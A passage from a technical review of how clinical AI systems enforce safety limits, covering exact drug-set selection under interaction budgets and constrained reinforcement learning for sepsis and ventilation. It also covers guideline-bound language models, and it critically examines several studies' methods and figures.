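A higher total score doesn't mean better treatment. With the original scores, greedy repair keeps amiodarone and exact selection drops it, but neither result shows whether the patient needed it. The scores come from past prescriptions, and nothing in the calculation represents an arrhythmia that only amiodarone controls. If a clinician marked amiodarone as essential, exact selection would return the same set as greedy repair. Omeprazole and vitamin D would be in that set only because the program has to return three drugs.

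### Exact selection as an integer program

Agarwal and colleagues write exact selection as an integer program, a standard type of optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $s_i$ be the score of drug $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the program selects it and 0 if not. For each flagged pair, $y_{ij}$ records whether both drugs are in the set. With $K$ drugs to choose and a budget of $B$ flagged pairs, the problem is

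$$
\text{maximize} \quad \sum_i s_i x_i
$$

subject to

$$
\sum_i x_i = K, \qquad \sum_{\text{flagged } (i,j)} y_{ij} \le B,
$$

$$
y_{ij} \ge x_i + x_j - 1, \qquad y_{ij} \le x_i, \qquad y_{ij} \le x_j .
$$

The program maximizes the total score over sets of exactly $K$ drugs with at most $B$ flagged pairs. The last three conditions ensure that the pairs are counted correctly. The first forces $y_{ij}$ to be 1 if the set contains both drugs, and the other two force it to be 0 if either drug is missing. Multiplying $x_i$ by $x_j$ would give the same count, but this type of solver requires conditions that contain only sums.

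There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose 27 drugs out of 151, too many to list. The solver instead splits the possible sets into groups and calculates a limit that no total in each group can exceed. In the running example, no allowed set with amiodarone can exceed 1.65, so once the solver has found the set worth 2.25, it can discard every set with amiodarone without checking them individually. When no groups are left to check, it has proved that no allowed set has a higher total than the one it found. The solver in the study by Agarwal and colleagues completed this proof for every patient.

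An earlier system, DrugRec, used logic instead of arithmetic. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased, Longitudinal and Coordinated Drug Recommendation through Multi-Visit Clinic Records*, wrote each flagged pair as a "not both" condition. In the running example, this gives

$$
(\lnot A \lor \lnot W) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot S) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot D),
$$

where the letters stand for selecting amiodarone, warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin. A computer can quickly find a set that meets all such conditions, but recommending no drugs at all always meets them. Finding the best-scoring set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every possible case. DrugRec therefore uses a shortcut that favors drugs with high probabilities.

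On MIMIC-III, this step lowered the DDI rate from 0.0774 to 0.0597. Agreement with doctors hardly changed (a Jaccard similarity of 0.5220 against 0.5240), and the average set shrank from 24 drugs to 22. The program can't have enforced a condition for every pair that the measure counts, because the DDI rate would then have been zero.

### How much exact selection gains

Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the same scores, set sizes and budgets to isolate the effect of the selection method. The scores came from FLAME, a recommender built on a language model (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*). FLAME normally builds a prescription one drug at a time, but this experiment used only the component that scores each drug separately.

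The data came from about 14,000 hospital visits in MIMIC-III, with a sixth held out for the final test. The graph had 151 drugs and 1,425 pairs flagged using TWOSIDES, the dataset mined from reports of suspected side effects. Each set had as many drugs as the model would have recommended without a limit, about 27 on average, so no method could reduce interactions by recommending fewer drugs. The three limits allowed up to 13.6%, 10% or 8% of the pairs in a set to be flagged, which is about 48, 35 or 28 pairs for 27 drugs.

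The table gives the Jaccard similarity with what doctors actually prescribed:

| Method | 13.6% budget | 10% budget | 8% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 0.4107 | 0.3920 | 0.3790 |
| Most conflicts first | 0.4155 | 0.4035 | 0.3937 |
| Most conflicts first, then swaps | 0.4186 | 0.4062 | 0.3963 |
| Exact selection | 0.4207 | 0.4112 | 0.4027 |

Exact selection is best under every budget, but not by much. At the strictest limit, it beats the best local method by 0.0064 (95% confidence interval 0.0049 to 0.0078), or one more correctly matched drug for every six patients. Its lead over greedy repair is larger, at about two more matched drugs for every three patients.

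Tightening the limit has a larger effect than switching from the best local method to exact selection. Between the loosest and strictest limits, exact selection lost 0.0180 in similarity, nearly three times its lead over the best local method, and greedy repair lost 0.0317. Before any limit was applied, about 15.2 of the 27 drugs recommended per patient matched the doctor's prescription. At the strictest limit, exact selection matched 14.7 and greedy repair 14.0. A developer who already uses greedy repair could therefore roughly halve the loss by switching to exact selection, without changing the model.

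Whether the lost matches matter is unclear, because some of the removed drugs may have been mistakes and others essential.

Exact selection also depends on the scale of the scores because it adds them, while greedy repair and removal by conflicts use only the order of the drugs. If one pair of drugs has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40 and another has 0.75 and 0.70, adding probabilities favors the second pair, 1.45 to 1.39. Adding log-odds, another common form of model output, favors the first, 4.19 to 1.95. Probabilities are the natural choice if the aim is to match prescriptions, because the sum of accurate probabilities is the expected number of matches. Agarwal and colleagues tried three scales with all three budgets, and exact selection beat the best local method in all nine combinations.

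A more serious problem is that the budget counts every flagged pair equally. With a budget of two in the running example, exact selection returns the original set of amiodarone, warfarin and simvastatin, with a total of 2.45. Replacing simvastatin with digoxin would lower the total by only 0.05 and still leave two flagged pairs. It would also avoid combining amiodarone with simvastatin, the only one of these pairs on the US government's high-priority list. The program keeps simvastatin because both sets fit the budget and the original has the higher total. A developer can rule out the pairs that almost nobody should take together by adding the condition $x_i + x_j \le 1$ for each one, and keep the budget for the rest.

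### Giving each interaction a price

HEM-Med, a recommender meant to work across many hospitals, uses severity directly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, give each interaction a price and subtract it from the set's total:

$$
\sum_{i \in Y} \ln p_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{flagged } (i,j) \text{ in } Y} \text{severity}_{ij} \,(1 - \rho_{ij})
$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of drug $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall weight of interactions. The term $\rho_{ij}$ increases with the support in the hospital records for combining drugs $i$ and $j$, and a higher value lowers the penalty. The full formula also rewards a plausible number of drugs and penalizes duplicates from the same class.

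In the running example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, all three interactions have a severity of 1, and $\rho$ is 0.9 for amiodarone with warfarin or digoxin and 0.2 for amiodarone with simvastatin. The part shown here then gives a penalty of 0.05 for each of the first two pairs and 0.40 for the third. The best set is amiodarone, warfarin and digoxin at −0.79, ahead of warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin at −0.87. The best set keeps amiodarone and leaves out simvastatin, but a yes-or-no ban on all three pairs would rule it out.

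Xiao and colleagues tested the system on intensive-care records from 149 US hospitals. Its DDI rate was 0.0831 with this selection step and 0.1254 without it, compared with about 0.117 in the doctors' prescriptions. The step also raised Jaccard similarity from 0.284 to 0.325. Interaction constraints do not usually improve similarity, and the gain may come partly from the terms for set size and duplicates.

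Reducing the penalty for common combinations is dangerous. Doctors may often combine two drugs because they know how to manage the risk, or because they overlook it, and $\rho$ is the same in both cases. The records then weaken a rule that was meant to correct them. A penalty also isn't a hard limit, even when the program applies it after training. If both drugs have high enough probabilities, the program will recommend them despite the penalty, even if nobody should take them together.

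### SEMPA and an audit with other rules

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* describes SEMPA, a language-model system in which one copy of the model proposes a prescription and a second criticizes it, for up to five rounds. A rule check then averages the severity of the interactions over all pairs of drugs in the set, counting a minor interaction as 0.1, a moderate one as 0.4 and a severe one as 1. If the average is above 0.5, a greedy repair step removes drugs. The repair step also removes any drug that acts on a protein that should be avoided given the patient's diagnoses.

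On 100 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, SEMPA had a DDI rate of 0.0172 and SafeDrug had 0.0764, with almost the same Jaccard similarity (0.312 and 0.307). The paper presents this as evidence that hard constraints can do better than training penalties. But the interaction limit is so loose that it can hardly have contributed. Even if every pair in a set had a moderate interaction, the average would be 0.4, still below the limit.

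The paper's own tests fit this reading. Removing both rules raised the DDI rate only from 0.0172 to 0.0181. In a separate test, the rate was 0.014 with a limit of 0.1 and 0.013 with a limit of 1.0, which no set can exceed. The low rate must therefore come mostly from the earlier steps. Removing the critic lowered the rate to zero, because the first model then proposed short, cautious prescriptions that left diagnoses untreated.

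The DDI rate is also weak evidence here because SEMPA's filter and the measure both use DrugBank. A program can score well just by following that list, and if DrugBank lacks a dangerous pair, the filter lets it through and the measure doesn't count it. The SEMPA team partly addressed this by auditing the same prescriptions against two sets of criteria that the filter doesn't use. The Beers Criteria, from the American Geriatrics Society, list drugs that are potentially inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. STOPP/START, also for older patients, lists prescriptions to avoid (STOPP) and treatments that doctors should consider but often leave out (START).

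Compared with RETAIN, an older recommender without interaction data, SEMPA had 61% fewer prescriptions flagged by Beers and 58% fewer flagged by STOPP, and it recommended 34% more of the treatments listed in START. These results are stronger evidence than the DDI rate because errors or gaps in DrugBank don't automatically carry over into the audit. START is especially useful because it counts omissions. A program that recommended nothing would avoid every Beers and STOPP flag but fail START completely.

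However, the paper reports the audit's results only as percentages, without the number of patients or the rules involved. RETAIN is also an easy comparison, because it recommends 24.4 drugs on average against SEMPA's 19.5 and so has more chances to break a rule. That 20% difference in drugs is unlikely to explain the 61% difference in flags, but SafeDrug would have been a tougher test. The language model's training text probably discussed these criteria too, so the audit may not be independent of the model, although it is independent of the filter.

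### When the patient needs a forbidden combination

Guidelines often recommend drugs that interact. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) checked the drugs recommended in 12 British national guidelines against the BNF, the standard British drug reference. They found 133 potentially serious interactions involving drugs from the type 2 diabetes guideline, 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The heart failure guideline did not explicitly discuss any of its 111. "Potentially serious" includes both pairs that doctors should avoid and pairs they may combine with caution and monitoring.

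One such interaction is between ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and diuretics that make the body retain potassium. The heart failure guideline recommends an ACE inhibitor for nearly all patients, and adds spironolactone, one of these diuretics, for those who still have severe symptoms. A ban on every pair with a potentially serious interaction would forbid this combination. In a published case of a 71-year-old with heart failure, SEMPA's final prescription included both spironolactone and lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor.

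A yes-or-no ban on combining amiodarone and warfarin leaves no room for prescribing both with monitoring. SEMPA had a similar problem with doses. The team inspected the 23 cases in which it agreed least with the doctors. In eight, the patient had poor kidney or liver function and the system dropped a whole class of drugs when it could have kept one at a lower dose. The critic didn't flag these removals because they maximized its safety score.

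If the developer specifies which drugs a patient needs, the program can at least detect the conflict. Suppose a patient needs both amiodarone and warfarin and the budget is zero. No set of drugs meets all the conditions, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. The program can then pass the case to a clinician or loosen a condition that the developer has marked as flexible. Without the information about need, the program would return warfarin, simvastatin and digoxin with no warning that it had left out amiodarone, which the patient needs.

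Another way to represent need is to choose among treatments for each disease. An early example is Kovalov and Bowles's *Avoiding Medication Conflicts for Patients with Multimorbidities*, which used a solver to find the set of drugs with the fewest and least severe conflicts. Bowles and Caminati extended the method in *Balancing Prescriptions with Constraint Solvers*. Their program follows the guideline for each disease and picks one option wherever the guideline offers a choice, so it can't avoid an interaction by leaving a disease untreated.

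Bowles and Caminati give an invented example in which one drug has an effectiveness score of 1,000 and its alternative has 900. A severe interaction between the first drug and a treatment for another disease subtracts 2,000 points, so the alternative is the better choice, with 900 points against −1,000. Bowles and Caminati accept that some patients will have interactions under every plan, so their program gives the clinician the three best plans to choose from. The scores depend on someone's judgment of how many points to subtract for an interaction.

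### When the list is wrong

A model may learn to ignore a mistake in a training penalty because it also learns from thousands of past prescriptions, but the same mistake in a hard limit affects every patient to whom the rule applies. For example, Dumbreck and colleagues found that two British sources gave different rules for the antidepressant amitriptyline. The manufacturer's product information ruled it out for anyone who had ever had a heart attack, while the BNF ruled it out only during the immediate recovery. A program that enforced the manufacturer's version would never recommend amitriptyline to someone who had a heart attack 20 years ago.

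SEMPA's published case contains an error of this sort. The patient took metformin at home and had an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 38. The critic flagged metformin as contraindicated, citing a DrugBank entry that gives a limit of 45, and the system replaced it with insulin. But the paper puts the contraindication below 30 and only advises against starting metformin at this patient's level. Stopping the drug may still have been right, because the patient had acute heart failure and low blood pressure. For a stable patient with the same kidney function, the entry would be a poor reason to stop it. When the team removed the DrugBank entries, the critic no longer flagged metformin, so the entry determined the result.

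Missing entries in the interaction list cause the opposite error. When a limit excludes a drug, the selection step selects a replacement with a good score and few flagged interactions. A drug that the list doesn't cover has no flagged interactions, so tighter limits increasingly favor drugs whose interactions nobody has recorded.

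## Limits on models that choose treatment step by step

Unlike a medication recommender, a treatment policy makes a new choice every few hours, and each choice affects the patient's condition at the next one. Developers can therefore place a limit on the treatment or on the patient's condition. The policy can guarantee only limits on treatment, because it chooses the doses but doesn't fully control measures of the patient's condition, such as lactate.

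### Why policies favor rare doses

Sepsis is the usual test case. Its main treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and the best doses for a given patient are uncertain. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) adapts an earlier policy trained on MIMIC-III. The state consists of nearly 50 facts about the patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. The policy chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The final reward is 15 points if the patient survives for 90 days and −15 if not. Intermediate rewards depend on lactate and on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24.

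The program learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the total reward that will follow. For each recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves the estimate toward

$$
r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),
$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The policy recommends the action with the highest value.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors actions that look good by luck. Suppose survival scores 15 points, death scores −15, and 80% of patients in some state survive whatever dose they get. Every dose then has a true value of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9 points. A dose that thousands of patients received will get an estimate close to 9, but a dose that only three received will get 15 if all three survived, which has a 51% chance of happening. With five such rare doses, there is about a 97% chance that at least one gets an estimate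 of 15, in which case the policy will recommend one of them. The inflated value also carries back to earlier states, because each step's target includes the highest value at the next step.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, grouped the conditions of MIMIC-III sepsis patients into 750 states. In 722 of them, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. A policy trained only to maximize survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, including large doses in 295. Some of these recommendations could improve on normal practice, but the disagreement is more likely due to small samples than to clinicians being wrong about most types of patient.

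### A limit on average cost

The standard way to add safety to such a policy is a constrained decision process. Besides the reward $r$, each step has a safety cost $c$, such as 1 whenever the patient's oxygen saturation is too low. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$
\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .
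$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients and chance events, and $d$ is the limit. Like an average DDI rate, the average cost can stay within its limit while a few patients have many violations, so the limit isn't a hard constraint on individual care.

One common training method combines the two goals with a weight $\lambda$:

$$
A = \frac{A^r - \lambda A^c}{1+\lambda}
$$

Here $A^r$ is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average action in that state, and $A^c$ is the same difference for cost. The program raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers $\lambda$ otherwise, much like EviDrug's feedback rule for interactions.

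### Forbidding actions, charging for states and staying near the data

A developer can also forbid an action by removing it from the options before the policy chooses. This works well when a guideline directly limits the treatment, as ventilator guidelines do by limiting settings that the policy selects. In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) added such guidelines to an existing ventilation policy, both as safety constraints and through the learning signal. Their estimates from patient records suggest that this could lower 90-day mortality while keeping ventilation gentle on the lungs.

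Rarity is a poor reason to forbid a treatment. Satija and colleagues called a treatment rare if it appeared fewer than 10 times in the training records for a given patient state. By this definition, clinicians gave more than one rare treatment per patient on average. The researchers also tested a cutoff of 100, deleting all rarer treatments from the training data. On a survival scale from −100 (everyone dies) to 100 (everyone survives), the ordinary policy's estimated score fell to 11, compared with 66 for clinicians.

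Penalizing unsafe patient states does not directly restrict the choice of treatment. The policy may use any dose as long as the expected penalty stays within a set limit, so this approach depends on correctly predicting how patients will respond.

Keeping the policy close to the data addresses the prediction problem. Satija and colleagues subtract 10 points for each rare treatment and also require, in every state,

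$$
\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon .
$$

The difference is between how often the new policy chooses action $a$ and how often clinicians do. The factor $e(s,a)$ is larger when there are fewer records of that action, so the policy can depart from normal practice where the data are plentiful but hardly at all where they are sparse. A version that gave survival and common practice equal weight recommended vasopressors in 93 of the 722 states, down from 562. However, a policy that stays close to the data also reproduces distortions in them, such as the withdrawal of vasopressors from dying patients that Ren and Liao suspect in MIMIC-III.

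### Sudden dose changes in an earlier policy

Jia and colleagues looked for hazards before choosing a constraint. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers reviewed the planned use of the policy and asked how giving a vasopressor could go wrong. One hazard they listed was a sudden change of dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, leaves the blood within minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

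The team then counted the test patients who had at least one change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses:

| Doses chosen by | Patients with a sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

The team modified the policy by giving it the change from the previous dose as an extra input and adding a penalty to the training loss for the part of any change above 0.75. They judged that the result met their requirement of being close to clinicians' practice, although the rate was still almost three times as high as clinicians'. They didn't report the effect of each modification separately.

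The policy's five vasopressor levels have typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a move between zero and the highest level exceeds the 0.75 threshold for a sudden change. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which is neither penalized nor counted as sudden.

This is a limit on the action, so the program could have reduced the 8% to zero by removing the highest level whenever the last dose was zero, and removing zero whenever the last dose was at the highest level. But clinicians made such changes in 60 patients, and some of these may have been emergencies in which a gradual increase would have been too slow. Jia and colleagues rely on a doctor for such cases, who in their planned workflow chooses a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation and then makes the final decision.

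### The guarded method of 2025

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines limits on the patient's state with a limit on distance from the data. It uses 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. The policy can choose any amount of fluid and any vasopressor dose, and its reward is higher when the SOFA score is lower. The state limits are an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

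The second safeguard, which the team calls a guardian, estimates how well the records cover each combination of patient state and dose. Combinations with too few similar records count as outside the data, and the policy must keep its expected visits to them below a limit. Earlier methods discouraged only unusual doses, but the guardian also covers unusual patient states, which a policy can reach through a series of doses that each look ordinary.

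To train the policies, the team built a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar cases in the records. They tested the two safeguards separately and together:

| Safeguards | Steps with a dose close to the clinicians' | Size of fluid changes, relative to clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 258 times | no estimate |
| State limits only | 0.004% | 76 times | no estimate |
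| Guardian only | 57.1% | 1.5 times | 2.32% |
| Both | 54.9% | 1.0 times | 1.38% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | – | 1 | 6.32% |

In the simulator, the policy with only state limits produced fewer unsafe states than the clinicians did, but it changed fluids 76 times as sharply and almost never chose a dose similar to theirs, so no doctor would follow it. It met the limits by choosing treatments for which the simulator had no comparable cases, which made the simulator's predictions for them unreliable. State limits are useful only when the model predicts the patient's state accurately.

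With both safeguards, the simulated patients had 49.8% fewer low-oxygen states and 19.6% fewer low-urine states than under the clinicians' treatment. The guardian alone reduced low-urine states by 19.0%, so the explicit urine limit added very little.

Yan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a policy that meets the guardian's limit will probably stay within the region the data cover. The experiments replace the guardian used in the proof with a faster substitute, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them. Even if it did, it would show only that the policy's treatments resemble those clinicians gave similar patients, not that those treatments were right.

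### MedGym's mixed cost

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built a benchmark with a separate simulator for each of 770 MIMIC-III sepsis patients. A policy sets oxygen, vasopressor and fluids at 20 decision points over 96 hours. At each point, the cost is

$$
c = \mathbf{1}[\text{vasopressor} \ge \bar v] + \mathbf{1}[\text{lactate} \ge 4.0] + \mathbf{1}[\text{oxygen saturation} \le 88\%],
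$$

where each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Lactate is in millimoles per liter, and $\bar v$ is a maximum dose. The average cost may not exceed 0.1, which allows two violations per patient over the 20 decisions. The dose term limits an action, while the other two limit the patient's state, and all three count equally.

The researchers tested policies on the simulators of 70 patients. These are the results for decisions at fixed intervals:

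| Policy trained on | SOFA score after 96 hours | Time with lactate below 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient's simulator | 5.63 | 97.5% |
| A model of ten similar patients | 6.61 | 91.5% |
| A model of 100 other patients | 7.34 | 89.2% |

A new patient has no simulator yet, so the first row is an upper bound that a hospital could not achieve. When the policies could also choose when to make the next decision, the average SOFA score over the whole period improved in all three groups, but the time with safe lactate fell in two of them. The differences are small and each policy was trained only once, but they illustrate that a better reward needn't mean fewer violations.

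Patients varied widely around the average of 89.2%. The standard deviation was 29.5 percentage points, close to the largest possible with that average, so most patients must have been below the lactate limit nearly all the time and about one in ten above it nearly all the time. The average cost would be about the same if every patient were above the lactate limit for a tenth of the time, so a limit on average cost can't distinguish the two cases.

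### When no treatment can meet the limit

Suppose a patient arrives with a lactate of 8 and the limit is 4. The best policy halves the lactate in 12 hours, and a poor one takes 24. Both violate the limit from the first step, so a penalty based only on whether the patient ever exceeded it would rate them the same. Counting the hours above the limit separates them, but it still penalizes the better policy for 12 hours that no treatment could have avoided. A hospital with sicker patients would record more violations even if its policy were better.

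The problem is worse under a stricter type of limit. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) requires the patient to stay in a safe region for the whole treatment period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This covers the time between decisions, when a patient can deteriorate unnoticed. But if $\alpha$ is 5% and 10% of patients arrive outside the safe region, no policy can meet the requirement.

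A limit that no policy can meet can also distort the treatment. If a patient's lactate in MedGym stays above 4.0 whatever the policy does, the average cost is at least 1, far above the limit of 0.1, so the weight $\lambda$ keeps rising. With MedGym's training settings and a starting value of zero, $\lambda$ would reach about 4.4, and the reward's share of the learning signal would fall to 18%. The lactate term is the same for every action and can't guide the policy, but the dose term still differs between actions. Training would therefore push the policy away from high vasopressor doses, even though the patient may be in severe shock and need them.

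MedGym's results can't show how often real patients are in this position. The policies trained on the patients' own simulators kept lactate below the limit almost all the time, so most violations by the other policies were avoidable in the simulation. But the simulator's equations assume that fluids lower lactate and vasopressors raise it, and they leave out blood pressure, which vasopressors are meant to improve. Any benefit from vasopressors therefore has to come from a correction that the simulator learns from the patient's record. MedGym's second test, on patients with hypotension, does include blood pressure.

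Yan and colleagues' oxygen limit has a related weakness. Their policy controls only fluids and vasopressors, but oxygen saturation depends heavily on oxygen supply and ventilation. Extra fluid can even make breathing worse.

A fairer constraint would count only the harm that the policy's action adds, compared with the best available treatment or with usual care. In the example above, that would be the 12 extra hours under the poor treatment. To calculate the added harm, a developer needs to know what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which the records don't contain. Until developers can calculate it, dose limits are a sounder basis for hard constraints, and a dangerous patient state is a better reason to call a clinician than to restrict the policy's options.

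### Why estimates from old records are weak evidence

The same missing information makes it hard to tell whether a policy would help patients. One approach gives more weight to recorded stays in which clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends, but few such stays exist. Yan and colleagues' best policy chose a dose close to the clinicians' in 54.9% of steps. If agreement at each step were independent, the chance of agreement throughout a 20-step stay would be 0.549²⁰, or about six in a million. The expected number of complete matches among 18,923 stays would then be about 0.1.

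Weighting also can't correct for doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose, which distort the evaluation just as they distort the training.

Satija and colleagues combined weighting with a predictive model, and their results show how misleading the estimates can be. The policy trained only for survival scored highest, at about 98 on the scale from −100 to 100, even though it recommended vasopressors in 562 states where clinicians usually gave none. The constrained policy, which balanced survival with common practice, scored 87, and clinicians scored 65. Satija and colleagues warn that such estimates are only a proxy and that their policies aren't ready for intensive care.

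A simulator can evaluate any policy, but it relies on assumptions where the records have gaps. Yan and colleagues' main result, a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, comes from simulated stays of about three days. They trained and evaluated the policy with the same kind of simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a dose saves lives, the policy will learn to give that dose and the evaluation will show the same false benefit.

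Fitting each patient separately doesn't solve this. Every MedGym simulator has about 50,000 adjustable values and is fitted to a single patient's stay. It can reproduce what happened under the treatment the patient received and still be wrong about every other treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that testing on another set of records wouldn't help, because each of those patients also received only one course of treatment. They describe MedGym as a tool for comparing algorithms, not for predicting the effects of treatment. Better evidence would have to come from studies that assign treatments deliberately, such as hospital trials.

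## Language models tied to guideline rules

Before a treatment policy chooses a dose, a program can remove the forbidden ones from its known set of options. This doesn't work for a large language model, because it writes free text that can mention any drug at any dose in many wordings. Developers have to apply the rules through the prompt, the training data, or a separate program that runs before or after the model.

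### Why a model's own knowledge is not a rule list

Language models learn a lot of pharmacology from their training text, but their answers about drug interactions are incomplete and unstable, which is one reason to give them an interaction list. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested three models on 750 scenarios that three clinical pharmacists had reviewed. In the hardest task, the models were given four to six drugs and had to name the one pair that interacts. They got 69% to 80% of these right and missed roughly a quarter of the pairs graded "avoid combination". When they had to judge whether a stated severity grade was correct for a pair, their answers often changed between nine runs of the same question. Blotske and colleagues point out that ordinary interaction software finds every pair in its database. However,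 the models they tested, GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B, were small or old.

A stronger model, ChatGPT-5, raised far too many alerts. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave it the drug list of each of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish teaching hospital on one day in September 2025. They asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions and compared its answers with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a reference product that hospitals subscribe to. ChatGPT-5 raised 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate gave only 80 of those drug pairs one of its two highest grades, D ("consider therapy modification") or X ("avoid combination"), and listed no interaction for 349.

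ChatGPT-5 rated all 349 of its alerts as major or contraindicated because the prompt asked only for interactions that severe. Nearly half of the alerts had no counterpart in UpToDate. Despite these extra alerts, ChatGPT-5 found only 59 of the interactions that UpToDate graded D and missed 25.

The study's headline figure measures something narrower. For the 84 patients with at least one D or X interaction in UpToDate, the team checked whether both systems gave the patient the same one of these two grades. They did for 55 patients, or 65.5%. Most of the grades were D, so two systems that assigned grades at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 57.1%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

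$$
\kappa = \frac{0.655 - 0.571}{1 - 0.571} \approx 0.19
$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The value of 0.19 shows that the two systems disagree about severity in patients who already have a serious interaction, but it does not measure how well ChatGPT-5 detects interactions.

UpToDate is only a comparator. Most pairs in commercial lists appear in only one list, so some of the 349 pairs may well be in another product, which Ceylan and colleagues didn't check. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which would mean that at least half the patients had none, but it also reports that 84 of 101 had a serious one. ChatGPT-5 received only drug names, without doses or kidney function, which makes it harder to tell a serious interaction from a harmless one.

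The model is also more than a year old. Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, tested ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but their 36 questions cover five topics in oral surgery, too few to estimate how often a model misses an interaction. Wang and colleagues, who built SafeRx-Agent, collected more data on newer models by asking GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict the drugs of MIMIC-IV patients without any safety check. At least one flagged pair appeared in 72% of GPT-5.2's sets and 94% of Sonnet 4.6's, compared with 30% of the real prescriptions. Both models suggested more drugs than the doctors had prescribed, which explains part of the gap. The models might also have recognized many of these pairs if asked about them directly, which the test didn't do.

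A language model would be a poor substitute for a drug-interaction list, even if it had learned every interaction. A hospital can read the list, look up the source of an entry and delete an entry that is wrong, but it can't do any of this with what a model has learned from its training text.

### Requested and enforced compliance

A system enforces a rule if a program prevents the violation whatever the model writes. It only requests compliance if the model receives the rule, or training based on it, and nothing happens when the answer breaks it. Many systems that their developers describe as guideline-based do some of each:

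| Design | What the software enforces | What it only requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline text in the prompt | which passages the model receives | that the answer follows them |
| Training on executable guidelines | which answers earn a reward during training | that the model applies the same logic to a new patient |
| Symbolic matcher before the answer | which rules apply to the recorded facts | that the answer uses the matching guidance |
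| Rule check after the answer | that every answer goes through the check and, in strict versions, that no failed answer goes out | that the model corrects a failed answer well |

With the first three designs, a model can still recommend amiodarone and simvastatin for the same patient, despite a rule against combining them. Only a strict check on the answer prevents this, provided that the check recognizes both drugs in the text and its interaction list contains the pair.

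### Guideline text in the prompt

The simplest design gives the model the relevant part of the guideline along with the patient's case. Guidelines are often too long to include in full, so developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits the guideline into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to the case and adds them to the prompt.

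Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, built such a system for meetings where British specialists decide on breast cancer treatment. It transcribes the discussion, summarizes each case, and searches 177 pages of NICE guidelines for the five closest recommendations. MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, then suggests treatments. It identified 32% of the treatments the specialists had chosen, compared with 14% for a proprietary model, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence for retrieval, because the test had only six cases and compared different models. The score also measures agreement with the specialists, who may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline.

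In this design, the software controls only the model's input. The prompt can include an instruction to follow the passages, but no program checks that the answer does. The search can also pick the wrong passages, because similarity of meaning is a poor test of whether a rule applies. For example, a note that a patient has "no history of kidney disease" resembles passages about kidney disease, and a contraindication that depends on one laboratory value may not resemble the case summary.

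### Training on executable guidelines

A developer can train the model on the guideline instead of supplying it with each question. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converted 841 US guideline documents into 2,793 small programs, each of which takes a patient's facts and returns the recommended action. A language model extracted the recommendations and checked the resulting decision trees, so the training data could contain translation errors like those clinicians found in the NICE rules.

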